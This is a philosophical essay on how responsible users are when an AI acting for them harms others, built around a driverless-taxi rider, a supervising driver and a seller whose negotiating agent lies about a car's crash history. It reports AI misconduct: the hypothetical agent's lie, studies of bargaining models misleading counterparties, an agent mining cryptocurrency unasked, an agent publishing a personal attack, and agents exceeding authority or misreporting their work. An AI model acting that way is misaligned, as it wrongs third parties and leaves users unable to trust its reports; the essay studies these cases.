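# The moral position of users when an AI acting for them harms others

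## Who the passive occupant is and what can be asked about them

People now let artificial intelligence do things they once did themselves or paid another person to do. Driverless taxis carry passengers, cars steer themselves while someone behind the wheel keeps watch, and software agents (programs that take a goal from a person and work out the steps) shop, book and bargain. Sometimes one of these systems harms someone else while serving its user. The user started the system and usually benefited from it, but did not choose the specific action that caused the harm, such as a swerve or a sentence in a message.

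A *passive occupant* is a person for whom an AI acts but who does not choose the particular action that harms someone. The word "occupant" comes from cars, but it can also cover someone at home while an AI agent negotiates for them.

The user's position became a practical matter in 2016 with two crashes, which Nyholm (2017) describes in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. In May, a Tesla in "autopilot" mode collided with a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man inside the car. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible." In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona, which Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, counts as the first pedestrian death in a self-driving crash.

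"Moral standing" here means a person's moral position in relation to a particular harm: what they owe, what others may fairly say to them, and what they may have to bear. Philosophers more often use the phrase for whether a being's interests count at all, and nobody doubts that a taxi passenger's do. It is also different from "standing to blame", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains as the authority to blame somebody, an authority that a hypocrite may lack even when the other person is at fault.

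### Three cases

The *rider* books a driverless taxi across town, sits in the back and reads. The rider can't reach any driving controls, only a button to request that the car pull over. A truck crosses the centre line, and in less than two seconds the taxi swerves onto the pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg. If the taxi had braked in its lane instead, the truck would probably have hurt the rider badly, and the pedestrian would have been unharmed.

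The *supervising driver* owns a car that steers and brakes by itself on city streets, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and take over when needed. After forty uneventful minutes, the driver looks away for six seconds. The car fails to slow for a cyclist and knocks her down, breaking her collarbone. A driver watching the road could have braked in time.

The *agent user* wants to sell a used car. They give a software agent the service records and tell it only to get the best price it can. The agent tells a buyer that the car has never been in a crash, although the records show repairs after a front-end collision. The buyer pays $9,000, about $1,500 more than she would have paid had she known. The agent user sees a message that the car has sold and does not open the conversation log.

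The car sale is the least familiar case, but it is realistic. Fortune's *This 30 year old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025) describes CarEdge, a service that negotiates with car dealers on a buyer's behalf for $40 a month. The company says the service brought one quote down from $37,356 to $35,600.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain with each other over rice, soap and other household goods. Another model scored how truthfully the better-informed side spoke about its own price limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness. A score of 1 meant statements that were technically true but misleading, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. When one side knew more than the other, all five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 in the informed role. Outright lies were rare, so the agent in the car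 sale, which lied, behaved worse than these models typically did. But training a model for profit made it even less honest, and an instruction to "get the best price" sets much the same goal.

### What it means for an AI to act for someone

All three users set a goal and leave a machine to decide how to reach it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats this division as a large part of what makes AI agency useful. A driverless taxi could not serve the public if the rider had to specify every action along the way, and there is no time to consult a human just before a crash. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Witherspoon and colleagues, 2024) builds the same division into its definition of an AI assistant, a system that plans and carries out sequences of actions on a user's behalf and in line with the user's expectations. The definition has to include expectations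 because instructions cannot cover everything. A short request in plain language cannot settle how to do a job, so users hand over discretion along with the task, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Agency law is an older model of this arrangement. As *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains, a *principal* agrees that an *agent* will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. The agent may do what the principal indicates and also has *implied authority* to do whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to need. For example, an agent given $100 to send a document overnight may choose the courier, but an agent who spends $150 has probably exceeded their authority and may have to cover the extra $50. The agent also owes the principal loyalty, and no principal can authorise a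 breach of the law.

A software agent broadly fits this model, but it does not agree to anything and cannot pay the $50. If a human broker had told the lie about the crash, the seller could reply that "get the best price" never covered fraud, and the broker would bear at least part of the blame and might have to pay. With a software agent, no one is in the broker's position. This is one way to get what philosophers call a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although no human meets the conditions for it.

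Nyholm doubts that the machine is so independent. He argues that an automated car acts in collaboration with humans who start, supervise and manage what it does, and that responsibility should depend on the roles within that collaboration. This description fits a supervising driver well but a rider poorly, since a rider starts a trip and supervises nothing.

Loyalty to the user does not settle how an agent should treat everyone else. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents a test of 75 items in which an agent must serve its principal while talking to a counterparty with other interests. In one example, a car seller will accept $12,000 but tells the agent to keep that figure private, and the agent fails if it reveals the figure. This seems right, because an agent can keep a seller's minimum to itself without wronging the buyer. Lying about the car would wrong the buyer,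 but lying to the counterparty is not among the six kinds of failure in the test.

An AI makes a *harmful tradeoff* when its choice protects or benefits its user but harms someone else or puts them at risk. The swerve and the lie are harmful tradeoffs, but the collision with the cyclist is not, because the supervising driver gained nothing from the car's failure to brake.

### Five features of passivity

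| | Rider | Supervising driver | Agent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice to use the system | Books one trip | Buys the car and switches the system on | Picks the agent and hands it the sale |
| Instructions given | A destination | A destination | "Get the best price", with nothing about honesty |
| Ability to foresee harm | Knows that cars sometimes hit people, but cannot foresee this swerve | Knows that the system can miss things, which is why someone must watch | Knows that sellers shade the truth, but may not know that agents do |
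| Ability to intervene | Can ask the car to pull over, which is no help within two seconds | Can brake or steer at any moment, if watching | Can forbid lies beforehand or read the log, but does not see the lie as it happens |
| Benefit received | The ride, and escape from injury | A less tiring journey | About $1,500 |

These features come in degrees, and a small change in the facts can greatly change how passive a person is. If the agent user had typed "say it has never been in a crash", they would have chosen the harmful action themselves and would not be a passive occupant at all. Instructions could make a rider less passive too. Nyholm reports proposals to let people choose their own car's "ethics settings", which the rider in the taxi cannot do. They might choose, for instance, whether the car puts its passengers first in a crash, and Nyholm observes that such a choice might make it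 easier to hold them responsible for the result.

Riders in real driverless taxis can intervene about as little as the rider in the invented one. *In-car features*, from the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes a "Pull over" option that makes the car look for a safe spot to stop. If the ride stops unexpectedly, Waymo asks passengers not to touch the steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal.

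The user of an agent seems better placed than a passive occupant, because they can write instructions and read a log. It is unclear how much this helps. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that negligence law, which depends on foreseeable harm, is hard to apply to users, and notes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. It predicts that the law will become easier to apply as the dangers of agents become common knowledge. Reading the log may also help less than one would hope. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about the ways agents go wrong, and the failures participants rated as most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

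Choosing, instructing and intervening are forms of control, and foresight is a form of knowledge, but a person can benefit without having either. If the $1,500 counts against the agent user, it is probably much more a reason for them to give the money back than a reason to blame them.

### Kinds of responsibility

A person can be responsible for a harm in one sense and not in another. For example, a driver has her car serviced on schedule, but one evening the steering fails and she hits a neighbour's parked car.

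The driver is *causally responsible*, because her driving helped to bring about the damage. She is not *blameworthy*, because nothing she did fell short. But she is *answerable*, meaning that she owes the neighbour an explanation. Discussing a similar accident in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the philosopher Antony Duff observes that the neighbour should not blame her straight away but could fairly criticise her if she walked off with a shrug. If she had neglected the servicing, her explanation would fail and the neighbour could blame her for that neglect.

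*Legal liability*, a requirement in law to pay or to undergo punishment, and fault can each occur without the other. If the law makes whoever was driving pay for the damage, the driver is liable even if they were careful. Duff gives criminal examples of such strict liability, including the offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled water, which a person can commit without any way of knowing it. Someone who breaks a neighbour's vase through mere carelessness is to blame but is not guilty of criminal damage in English law, because that offence requires at least recklessness.

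A dented car does not illustrate *liability to harm* well, so suppose that the car with the failed steering is heading for a child. A passer-by can stop it only by ramming it into a ditch, which will bruise the driver. If the driver has lost, through her own conduct, the right not to be bruised in this way, she is liable to that harm and the passer-by does not wrong her. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, separates liability from desert. If she deserved the bruises, there would be some reason to inflict them even if the child were in no danger, whereas liability gives no such reason. McMahan also holds that a driver can be liable without being to blame, which many people find surprising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* records disagreement about exactly what liability to harm means.

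Authors use these words differently. Duff's "liability" covers what is called blameworthiness here, and some philosophers use "answerability" only for cases where an action reflects the person's own judgments about what matters.

The driver whose steering failed offers an excuse, and in doing so admits that she hit the car. Duff contrasts this with a flat denial of responsibility, such as saying that Jones was driving. The rider can come close to a flat denial, because the taxi hit the pedestrian while the rider was reading. The supervising driver cannot say this as easily, because their job was to watch the car. The agent user didn't lie to the buyer, but their agent did so to sell their car, and it seems fair for the buyer to expect some reply from them. The buyer may have trouble getting one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) finds that the person who grants an agent permission is often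 not the person who needs a remedy, and that outsiders rarely get notice of what an agent has done or a way to challenge it.

### The control and knowledge conditions

On the usual view, a person is blameworthy for a harm only if they had enough control over what they did and knew, or ought to have known, what they were doing and what might result. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces both conditions back at least to Aristotle. Duff illustrates them with two people who break a Ming vase but are not to blame. One lacks control because a running child knocks them into the vase, and the other lacks knowledge because they open a door onto a vase that was not there a moment ago.

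Ignorance does not always excuse a person who causes harm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. John seems blameless if he had no way to tell what the button did, but if he failed to read a conspicuous warning sign above it, his ignorance may be his own fault. Most philosophers think that such culpable ignorance does not fully excuse.

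Some philosophers reject the two-condition view because they treat knowledge as a part of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. Attributionists challenge the view more seriously. They tie blame to what a person's conduct shows about their judgments and attitudes, and they allow blame for things outside the person's control. An attributionist might find little fault with the rider but could well blame an agent user who learned of the lie and did not care.

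Philosophers also disagree about how much a person must foresee. Some require the person to believe that an event of exactly the kind that occurred might follow, while others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. The rider foresaw nothing like a swerve onto the pavement, and so is not to blame on the strict reading. On the loose reading, every rider meets the knowledge condition, because everyone knows that cars sometimes injure people. Every bus passenger meets it too, which suggests that the loose reading needs some threshold of risk to be useful in judging blame. In any case, the rider had almost no control once the trip began.

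The supervising driver could have braked and knew about the duty to watch. Any excuse would have to be that people find it hard to keep watching a machine that is nearly always right. The agent's user had modest control, since they could have added a line to the instructions forbidding false statements. Whether they should have done so depends on what an ordinary seller can be expected to know about how these agents bargain.

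## Whether the user is responsible for what the AI did

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that if blame requires control and knowledge, there may be nobody to blame for harm caused by a machine that nobody can predict or supervise. Later writers on AI and responsibility usually start from this paper, if only to disagree with it.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with machines that do not learn. The maker specifies how a device will behave, usually in a manual, and whoever uses it accepts responsibility for what it does within that specification. The same is true of a candle, although its specification is unwritten. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody lighting a candle expects to have to control an explosion.

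A machine that keeps learning while it works upsets this arrangement, because no manual can list what it will do. Matthias imagines a later version of AIBO, Sony's toy robot dog, that learns to save its battery by galloping, then gallops into a small child and injures him. The parents switched the robot on and Sony built it, but neither chose to make it gallop, and Matthias suggests that perhaps nobody could have foreseen it. The parents are much like a passive occupant.

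For a user, the argument runs as follows:

1. The AI's choice caused the harm.
2. The user could not have predicted that choice.
3. The user could not have controlled it.
4. A person is to blame for a harm only if they could have predicted and controlled what caused it.
5. So the user is not to blame for the harm.

A blameless user does not by itself create a responsibility gap. The manufacturer must also be blameless, and blaming the machine must make no sense. Otherwise the user is like a blameless bus passenger, and the fault may lie with the company. Matthias told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

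The conclusion also concerns only blame for what the machine did, not blame for the user's own conduct. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from traffic in its building and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. He argues that the manufacturer is not to blame for that failure, but might still be at fault for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. Similarly, a user might be at fault for carelessly setting a machine to work, even if nobody could have predicted what it did next.

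### Whose act it was

People can do harm through machines, although saying that the AI's choice caused the harm seems to distance the user from it. Philosophers distinguish *doing* harm, such as pushing a swimmer under, from *allowing* it, such as failing to throw a drowning swimmer a rope. Many think that doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard asks how the distinction applies when nobody is driving.

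In Woollard's main case, adapted from one by the philosopher Frances Kamm, a self-driving car is taking an injured passenger to hospital down a narrow road when it comes to a trapped pedestrian. The passenger will die if the car stops, but the car will kill the pedestrian if it carries on. Woollard thinks the car should have to stop, just as a trolley driver would, and that a constraint against doing harm best explains why. The taxi's swerve is similar because it injures a pedestrian to save the rider from something else. But the pedestrian loses much less than a life, so Woollard's case gives a reason against the swerve but doesn't settle whether it was wrong.

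Such constraints normally apply to agents, which makes them hard to apply to self-driving cars. Lightning that strikes a walker does not breach a constraint, and on the traditional view a self-driving car is no more a moral agent than lightning is. An ordinary car does not raise this problem, because people treat it as an extension of the driver's body and count the driver as doing what the car does. Woollard thinks nobody yet has a settled understanding of self-driving cars, but does not accept that the constraint therefore stops applying, because pedestrians would then lose its protection.

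A machine is probably an extension of a person only if that person controls it. If so, the taxi is no more an extension of its rider than a bus is of its passengers. If the swerve breached a constraint, the people who decided how the taxi would behave are much more plausibly the ones who breached it.

The supervising driver could be seen as either doing harm or allowing it. If the car is an extension of the driver, the driver knocked the cyclist down. Woollard points out that a trolley driver can run someone over without doing anything, so it doesn't matter that the car driver's hands were off the wheel. If the car is instead a separate thing in the driver's care, the driver failed to stop it, which is closer to allowing harm. I doubt this difference changes the driver's responsibility much, because the driver had switched the car on and taken on a specific duty to watch it. Similarly, a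 dog owner who drops the lead is hardly less responsible for a bite because the dog did it.

The false statement about the crash is different again, because the agent made it to the buyer on the seller's behalf. Someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith misleads people without lying to them. Similarly, the seller seems to have misled the buyer through the agent without lying to her.

### What the user could have predicted

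When Matthias says that nobody could predict the machine's behaviour, he means the particular act. In a footnote, he dismisses the reply that its behaviour is statistically predictable. He writes that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible.

A user who could not have predicted exactly what an AI would do may still be responsible for the harm it caused. People regularly blame each other for taking risks whose exact outcome nobody could have predicted. A drunk driver does not know whether a pedestrian will step into the road, but is still to blame because the risk was serious and easy to avoid.

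A user's knowledge of the odds can therefore matter a great deal. Suppose that agents told only to get the best price lie about something important in one sale out of fifty, and that a typical lie costs the buyer $1,500. The buyer's expected loss is then $30 per sale, and the seller could type a sentence forbidding false statements in a few seconds. The sentence may not always work, but leaving it out is hard to defend if the seller knows the odds. The rider has no such easy precaution. A taxi with a human driver would also put pedestrians at some risk, and no instruction from the rider would have changed the swerve.

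The odds in this example are invented, and it is harder to say what a seller can be expected to know. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. He also collects real incidents. An agent that Alibaba was training started mining cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to and the task did not require it. In February 2026, a programmer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on them after they rejected its code.

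Krook concludes that the user in the pyramid scheme lacks criminal intent and that the law may find nobody responsible. But someone can be careless without intending harm, and in Krook's examples users have some of the foresight that Matthias thought they lacked. Knowing only that agents are unpredictable would not help a seller much, because that covers outcomes as different as lying and wasting time. Krook also quotes a more useful warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a system pursuing an objective will often sacrifice whatever its user forgot to mention. The agent's user forgot to mention honesty, and bargaining models have been found to mislead people when the models have more information than the other side. A misleading sales pitch was therefore a foreseeable kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted the particular lie.

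Still, much of this evidence comes from specialists, and an ordinary seller in 2026 may never have seen it. Not knowing about it is a weaker excuse for a seller who works with agents every day than for one who has just downloaded an app.

Matthias might answer that society cannot do without unpredictable machines, and he may be right about his examples, which are planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. But people sold used cars for a century without software agents, so a private seller who finds an agent too unpredictable can write the messages themselves.

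### What the user could have controlled

According to Matthias, a human cannot supervise a machine when it has better information than its operator, as a navigation computer might, or when it works too fast or handles too many variables for anyone to follow. The swerve took less than two seconds, so the rider could not have supervised it even with a steering wheel.

Neither of Matthias's descriptions fits the supervising driver, who had control and did not use it. But the duty to monitor is hard to keep up, which may partly excuse the driver.

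A user can also exercise control before the act. The agent user was not present for the lie, but had chosen the agent and written its instructions. Many critics of Matthias use earlier decisions like these to trace responsibility from a machine back to a person. This works only if the earlier decision was itself faulty. The rider's earlier decision was to book a taxi, which was not wrong, so this method does not make the rider responsible for the broken leg.

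### Whether anything is missing

The argument that the user is not responsible holds for the rider, fails for the supervising driver and is doubtful for the agent user. Where it holds and nobody else is at fault either, there is a further question about what kind of responsibility is missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there are at least four responsibility gaps and that Matthias dealt with only one of them. They also think that machine learning is only one of the causes, since a large bureaucracy can create such gaps without any AI.

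Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the problem that worried Matthias a *culpability gap*, in which a harm occurs and everyone involved has a good excuse. They worry that people who expect to escape blame will take less care, that victims will be less likely to get compensation, and that people with no proper target for their anger will blame a scapegoat. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as they feasibly can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that nobody has yet worked out what reasonable care means for AI, as engineers have for bridges. Their answer is fair for now, but better standards could solve the problem.

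A *moral accountability gap* arises when people cannot explain their own decisions to each other because an opaque system played a part in them. For example, a doctor might be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. A seller whose AI agent lied to a buyer might be equally unable to explain why it lied. But the buyer can still ask why the seller gave the agent such a bare instruction, and the seller can answer that without knowing anything about neural networks.

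In a *public accountability gap*, officials may be unable to explain a decision because a private company's software produced it. This has little to do with private users. One could also reply that the company's secrecy often comes from the contract, and that an agency can refuse to buy systems it can't explain.

Finally, there is an *active responsibility gap* when people who design or use AI are unaware of their duties to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil them. One example is a seller who never considers how an agent will treat buyers. "Gap" is an odd word for this, because people still have a duty when they fail to notice it, and the seller is neglecting theirs.

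*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* argues that responsibility gaps should be divided differently, into cases where it is hard to identify who is to blame and cases where control is in the wrong place. The buyer's problem is mostly of the first kind. She may not know whether to blame the seller's instructions or the developer's product, but that doesn't mean neither was at fault.

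Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the reasoning, if people can trace responsibility to some human, that human fills the supposed gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target either, the demand for someone to blame was mistaken. This is persuasive about the swerve if the taxi's makers took every reasonable care, since the broken leg would then be an accident. It is less persuasive about the lie, because blame normally helps to discourage deception and to get victims their money back. Even if no one is a fitting target for blame, something else would have to do both.

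In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes some of them. He focuses on tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves a moral stain. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients faces such a choice. People can pretend that the choice is not tragic, make it and live with the distress, or hand it to someone else, who then bears the distress. A machine feels no distress, so handing it the choice causes less distress overall. But this works only if people do not then insist on holding whoever delegated the choice responsible.

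The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a choice does not reduce responsibility for the result. If hospital managers let a machine allocate their budget and the allocation turns out badly, they seem just as responsible as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the resulting choice is not, as when two parties sensibly take a dispute to an arbitrator. He adds that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice.

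Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and reliable machines, so it does not help the agent user, who faced no conflict of obligations that could excuse a lie, or the supervising driver, whose car failed to brake. The taxi's swerve may have been a tragic choice, but an arbitrator is supposed to be neutral, and a taxi that favours its passenger is more like an arbitrator hired to win for one side. Danaher's argument would therefore protect the rider better if the taxi gave the pedestrian's safety equal weight.

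Some authors would fill the gap by holding the AI itself responsible. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, compare certain agents to ships, which a court can seize when their owners are out of reach. They mainly have in mind agents with no owner or no identifiable owner. The car seller is easy to find, so the proposal would not excuse them. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) instead places responsibility entirely with human actors and institutions, which leaves open how much of it belongs to the user.

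### Answering for a harm without fault

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that when AI causes harm, there are usually too many responsible people rather than too few, where "responsible" means answerable, not blameworthy. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. He calls this *strict* answerability because it requires no fault.

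His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who takes every care but, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver caused the death, and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people, so he must answer to the parents if they ask. He might say only that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control, but he may not treat the death as nothing to do with him.

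Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Likewise, the driver's obligation to protect pedestrians does not disappear when he fails to protect one, and the next best thing includes giving that pedestrian's parents an honest answer. Kiener calls this an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, and other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, so the lorry driver would not be answerable.

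With AI, many people can meet Kiener's condition at once. In one example, an engineer's software speeds a car up when fog seems to clear, and the car's owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well. Neither change alone would cause a crash, but together they do. Both people are answerable, and adding more contributors would not excuse either. Kiener admits this creates a difficulty, since victims can't realistically question everyone, and picking out a few people would be arbitrary.

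The account easily fits the supervising driver, because drivers must guard against hitting cyclists. The driver would owe the cyclist an answer even if they had been watching but braked too late. The account also fits the agent user, provided that people who sell through an agent must guard against deceiving buyers, just as people who sell directly must.

The rider is a harder case. Booking the taxi contributed to the accident, since otherwise the taxi would have been somewhere else. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in the use of AI shares a general obligation to guard against its normal risks. If that includes passengers, the rider is answerable for the broken leg, but then every bus passenger is answerable when the bus hits someone, which is hard to believe. Kiener says specifically that users of autonomous vehicles must operate them within their limits and stay alert to take over.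 The rider has no way to take over, and could meet the first requirement just by riding normally. It seems better to say that the rider has no relevant obligation and is not strictly answerable.

Kiener also suggests that, under a fair system of answerability, no one would need to be blamed unless an inquiry found some fault. An explanation may satisfy a grieving family who want to understand what happened, but it won't recover the $1,500 the car buyer lost. Whether someone who isn't at fault should pay is a separate question.

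### Two drivers and one cyclist

Suppose two supervising drivers, Priya and Tom, own the same model of car and behave in exactly the same way. Each looks away for six seconds, during which neither car would brake for a cyclist. Priya's car hits a cyclist, who breaks her collarbone. The road in front of Tom's car is empty, and he never learns that anything was wrong.

This is a case of *moral luck*, in which a person's moral position seems to depend on things beyond their control. In the usual example, two drivers are equally drunk, but only one kills a child. Most people blame that driver far more, although the drivers differ only in whether a child happened to be in the way.

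People may react this way partly because they treat a crash as evidence of worse driving, but Priya and Tom drove identically. A common reply separates how much a person is to blame from how many things they are to blame for. Priya and Tom were equally careless and deserve equal criticism for it, but Priya is also responsible for an injury and must answer to the cyclist she hurt. This view seems the most plausible, but it has the awkward consequence that someone who broke a stranger's collarbone deserves no more blame than someone who glanced away on an empty road.

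The Prindle Institute's *Driving with the Machine* applies moral luck to self-driving cars. The author rides in a Tesla with a former student, Charlie, who supervises the car's self-driving software and calls it Ego. The article concludes that Charlie and Ego are driving together. People who share an activity can share praise for what one of them does, as when a medical team is praised for a member's quick thinking, and they can share blame in the same way. Since Ego cannot be morally responsible, the article argues, Charlie may be "on the moral hook" for its conduct as well as his own.

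Sharing the driving with software does seem to increase the role of luck. In an ordinary car, a habit of looking away for six seconds would probably cause trouble before long. A self-driving car compensates for nearly all such lapses. Whether one hurts somebody therefore depends on a rare software failure, and Priya couldn't control when that would happen, although she could control her attention.

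Bad luck alone, however, does not make a user responsible. The Prindle author's argument is strongest for a negligent driver who would have prevented the crash by paying attention, and the author concedes that many people would not hold a careful driver responsible. Likewise, if two riders take identical trips and only one trip ends in a swerve, neither rider did anything wrong. Two sellers who give the same bare instruction are more like Priya and Tom. Even if one agent happens to mention the repairs and the other denies them, both sellers left the buyer's interests to chance.

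### The three cases

The rider is not to blame for the pedestrian's broken leg. They should help if they can and tell the pedestrian what they saw, as a decent bystander would. They may have a further reason to do so because the pedestrian was injured instead of them. The rider would bear some blame if they had known of a dangerous fault in these taxis and booked one anyway.

The supervising driver is to blame for looking away. They are also to blame for the cyclist's injury, unless the difficulty of watching a reliable machine excuses them. The manufacturer may also be at fault because the car missed a cyclist in plain view, but that would not reduce the driver's fault, since the driver was there because the car might miss something.

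The seller who used the agent owes the buyer an explanation, and will have to read the conversation log to give a proper one. They are not to blame in the way a liar would be, but they are somewhat to blame for telling the agent only to get the best price, if they knew or should have known how such agents behave. A first-time user may have a good excuse, but it covers only what happened before they learned of the lie. If the buyer complains and the seller ignores the complaint and keeps the $1,500, the seller alone is responsible for that choice.

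## Failing to watch and intervene: automation bias as fault or excuse

The supervising driver's only job was to watch the road, and they looked away for six seconds. People are bad at watching machines that rarely fail, so this job may be harder than it seems. The agent user who never opened the conversation log might offer a similar excuse.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow or fail to check an automated system, even when other evidence shows it is wrong. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), it erodes people's ability to meaningfully control AI systems. Blame normally requires control, so automation bias looks like an excuse. But it could also be the fault itself, because someone who trusts a machine too much may have been careless.

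*Complacency*, a term closely related to automation bias, means watching an automated system less closely than one should. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a US government investigation of the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, gives two definitions. One, from a NASA report, describes "self-satisfaction" based on an unjustified assumption that all is well, which sounds like a vice. The other draws on a 2010 review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey and describes paying too little attention to a system, typically because it seldom fails, which sounds more like something that would happen to almost anyone.

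### What the early experiments found

In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the automated system did not detect it. The supervising driver made this error, since the car did not react to the cyclist and the driver was not looking. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when someone follows a satnav past a no-entry sign.

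The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in research for NASA in the late 1990s. In one experiment, which she describes in *Automation*, 80 students performed a simulated flying task on a computer. They had to track a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six occasions. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that their other instruments were always right.

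Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or about 41%, while students without an aid missed 0.18, or 3%. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% obeyed all six.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes was evidently not enough to keep them checking it, so informing users better may not make them more watchful. Students who felt that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, but this correlation does not establish whether the attitude caused the errors.

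Relying on the aid was not foolish overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to 84. Students with the aid also caught more than half of the events it missed, so the experiment shows that checking a machine is difficult but possible.

Watching for errors is probably harder in a car. The aid in Skitka's experiment went wrong about once every five or six minutes, whereas a good automated car can go for weeks without a serious mistake. The NTSB, summarizing the research, says that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a better system tends to make its operator more complacent. It cites evidence from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. But a driver has much more reason to pay attention than a student earning course credit.

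### Checking a software agent

People who use software agents increasingly hand over whole tasks. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that users delegated a task to its coding agent in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% that August. They also searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work, and found 4,367. Some agents had exceeded their authority, and others had misreported what they had done. The researchers paraphrase one user who checks most of the agent's actions and finds that the work takes several times longer than doing it alone. A duty to check everything would therefore defeat the purpose of having an agent.

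Skitka's students could always check an accurate gauge, but the user of an agent may have only the agent's own summary. If that summary is false, reading it carefully will not help. The car seller was better placed because the conversation log contained the lie.

In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a particular failure thought it was easier to notice than people who only considered it plausible did. This is some reason to expect more of experienced users. But the survey asked people how noticeable failures are and did not test whether they noticed them, so it has no error rates to compare with Skitka's.

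### A duty that people cannot fulfil

If most people cannot watch a reliable machine properly, it may be wrong to require them to. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) make this argument about self-driving cars in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, though they begin by defending a duty to watch. If automated cars reduced accidents by 15%, and attentive users would reduce deaths by another 15%, users would seem to be obliged to pay attention and intervene. This duty would cover only dangers that a user could reasonably be expected to anticipate in time.

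Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's doubts begin when automated cars drive at least as safely as the average person. German statistics for 2005 to 2009 show about one accident involving injury for every 1.46 million kilometres driven. If automated cars do better than this, an otherwise idle user has to look out for something that happens perhaps once every two million kilometres, or about once in 133 years for someone who travels 15,000 kilometres a year. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think few people could concentrate under these conditions. They add that a user who overrides the car when nothing is wrong may cause an accident.

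Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that if the state blames a user for a death because they failed to intervene, when the user never had a real chance to do so, it says something false and damaging about them, which is a form of defamation. They rely on the legal theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, who argue that when the state convicts someone of a crime, it tells the public that the person did wrong, and must therefore get it right. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think this defamation is wrong even when the accusation is only negligence, and worse when it comes with the authority of the state. They therefore accept a duty to intervene as an interim measure, to be dropped once people can no longer intervene effectively.

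The defamation argument is persuasive, but the attention estimate supports it less than it seems to. The German figure counts accidents, whereas a supervising driver has to watch for every situation where the car needs help. A car that needs help every 500 kilometres would be very dangerous alone, but with a good driver it might hardly ever crash, and its mistakes would regularly remind the driver to watch. The estimate applies best to cars that almost never need help. The difficulty is with cars in between, which work well enough that people stop watching but still need supervision.

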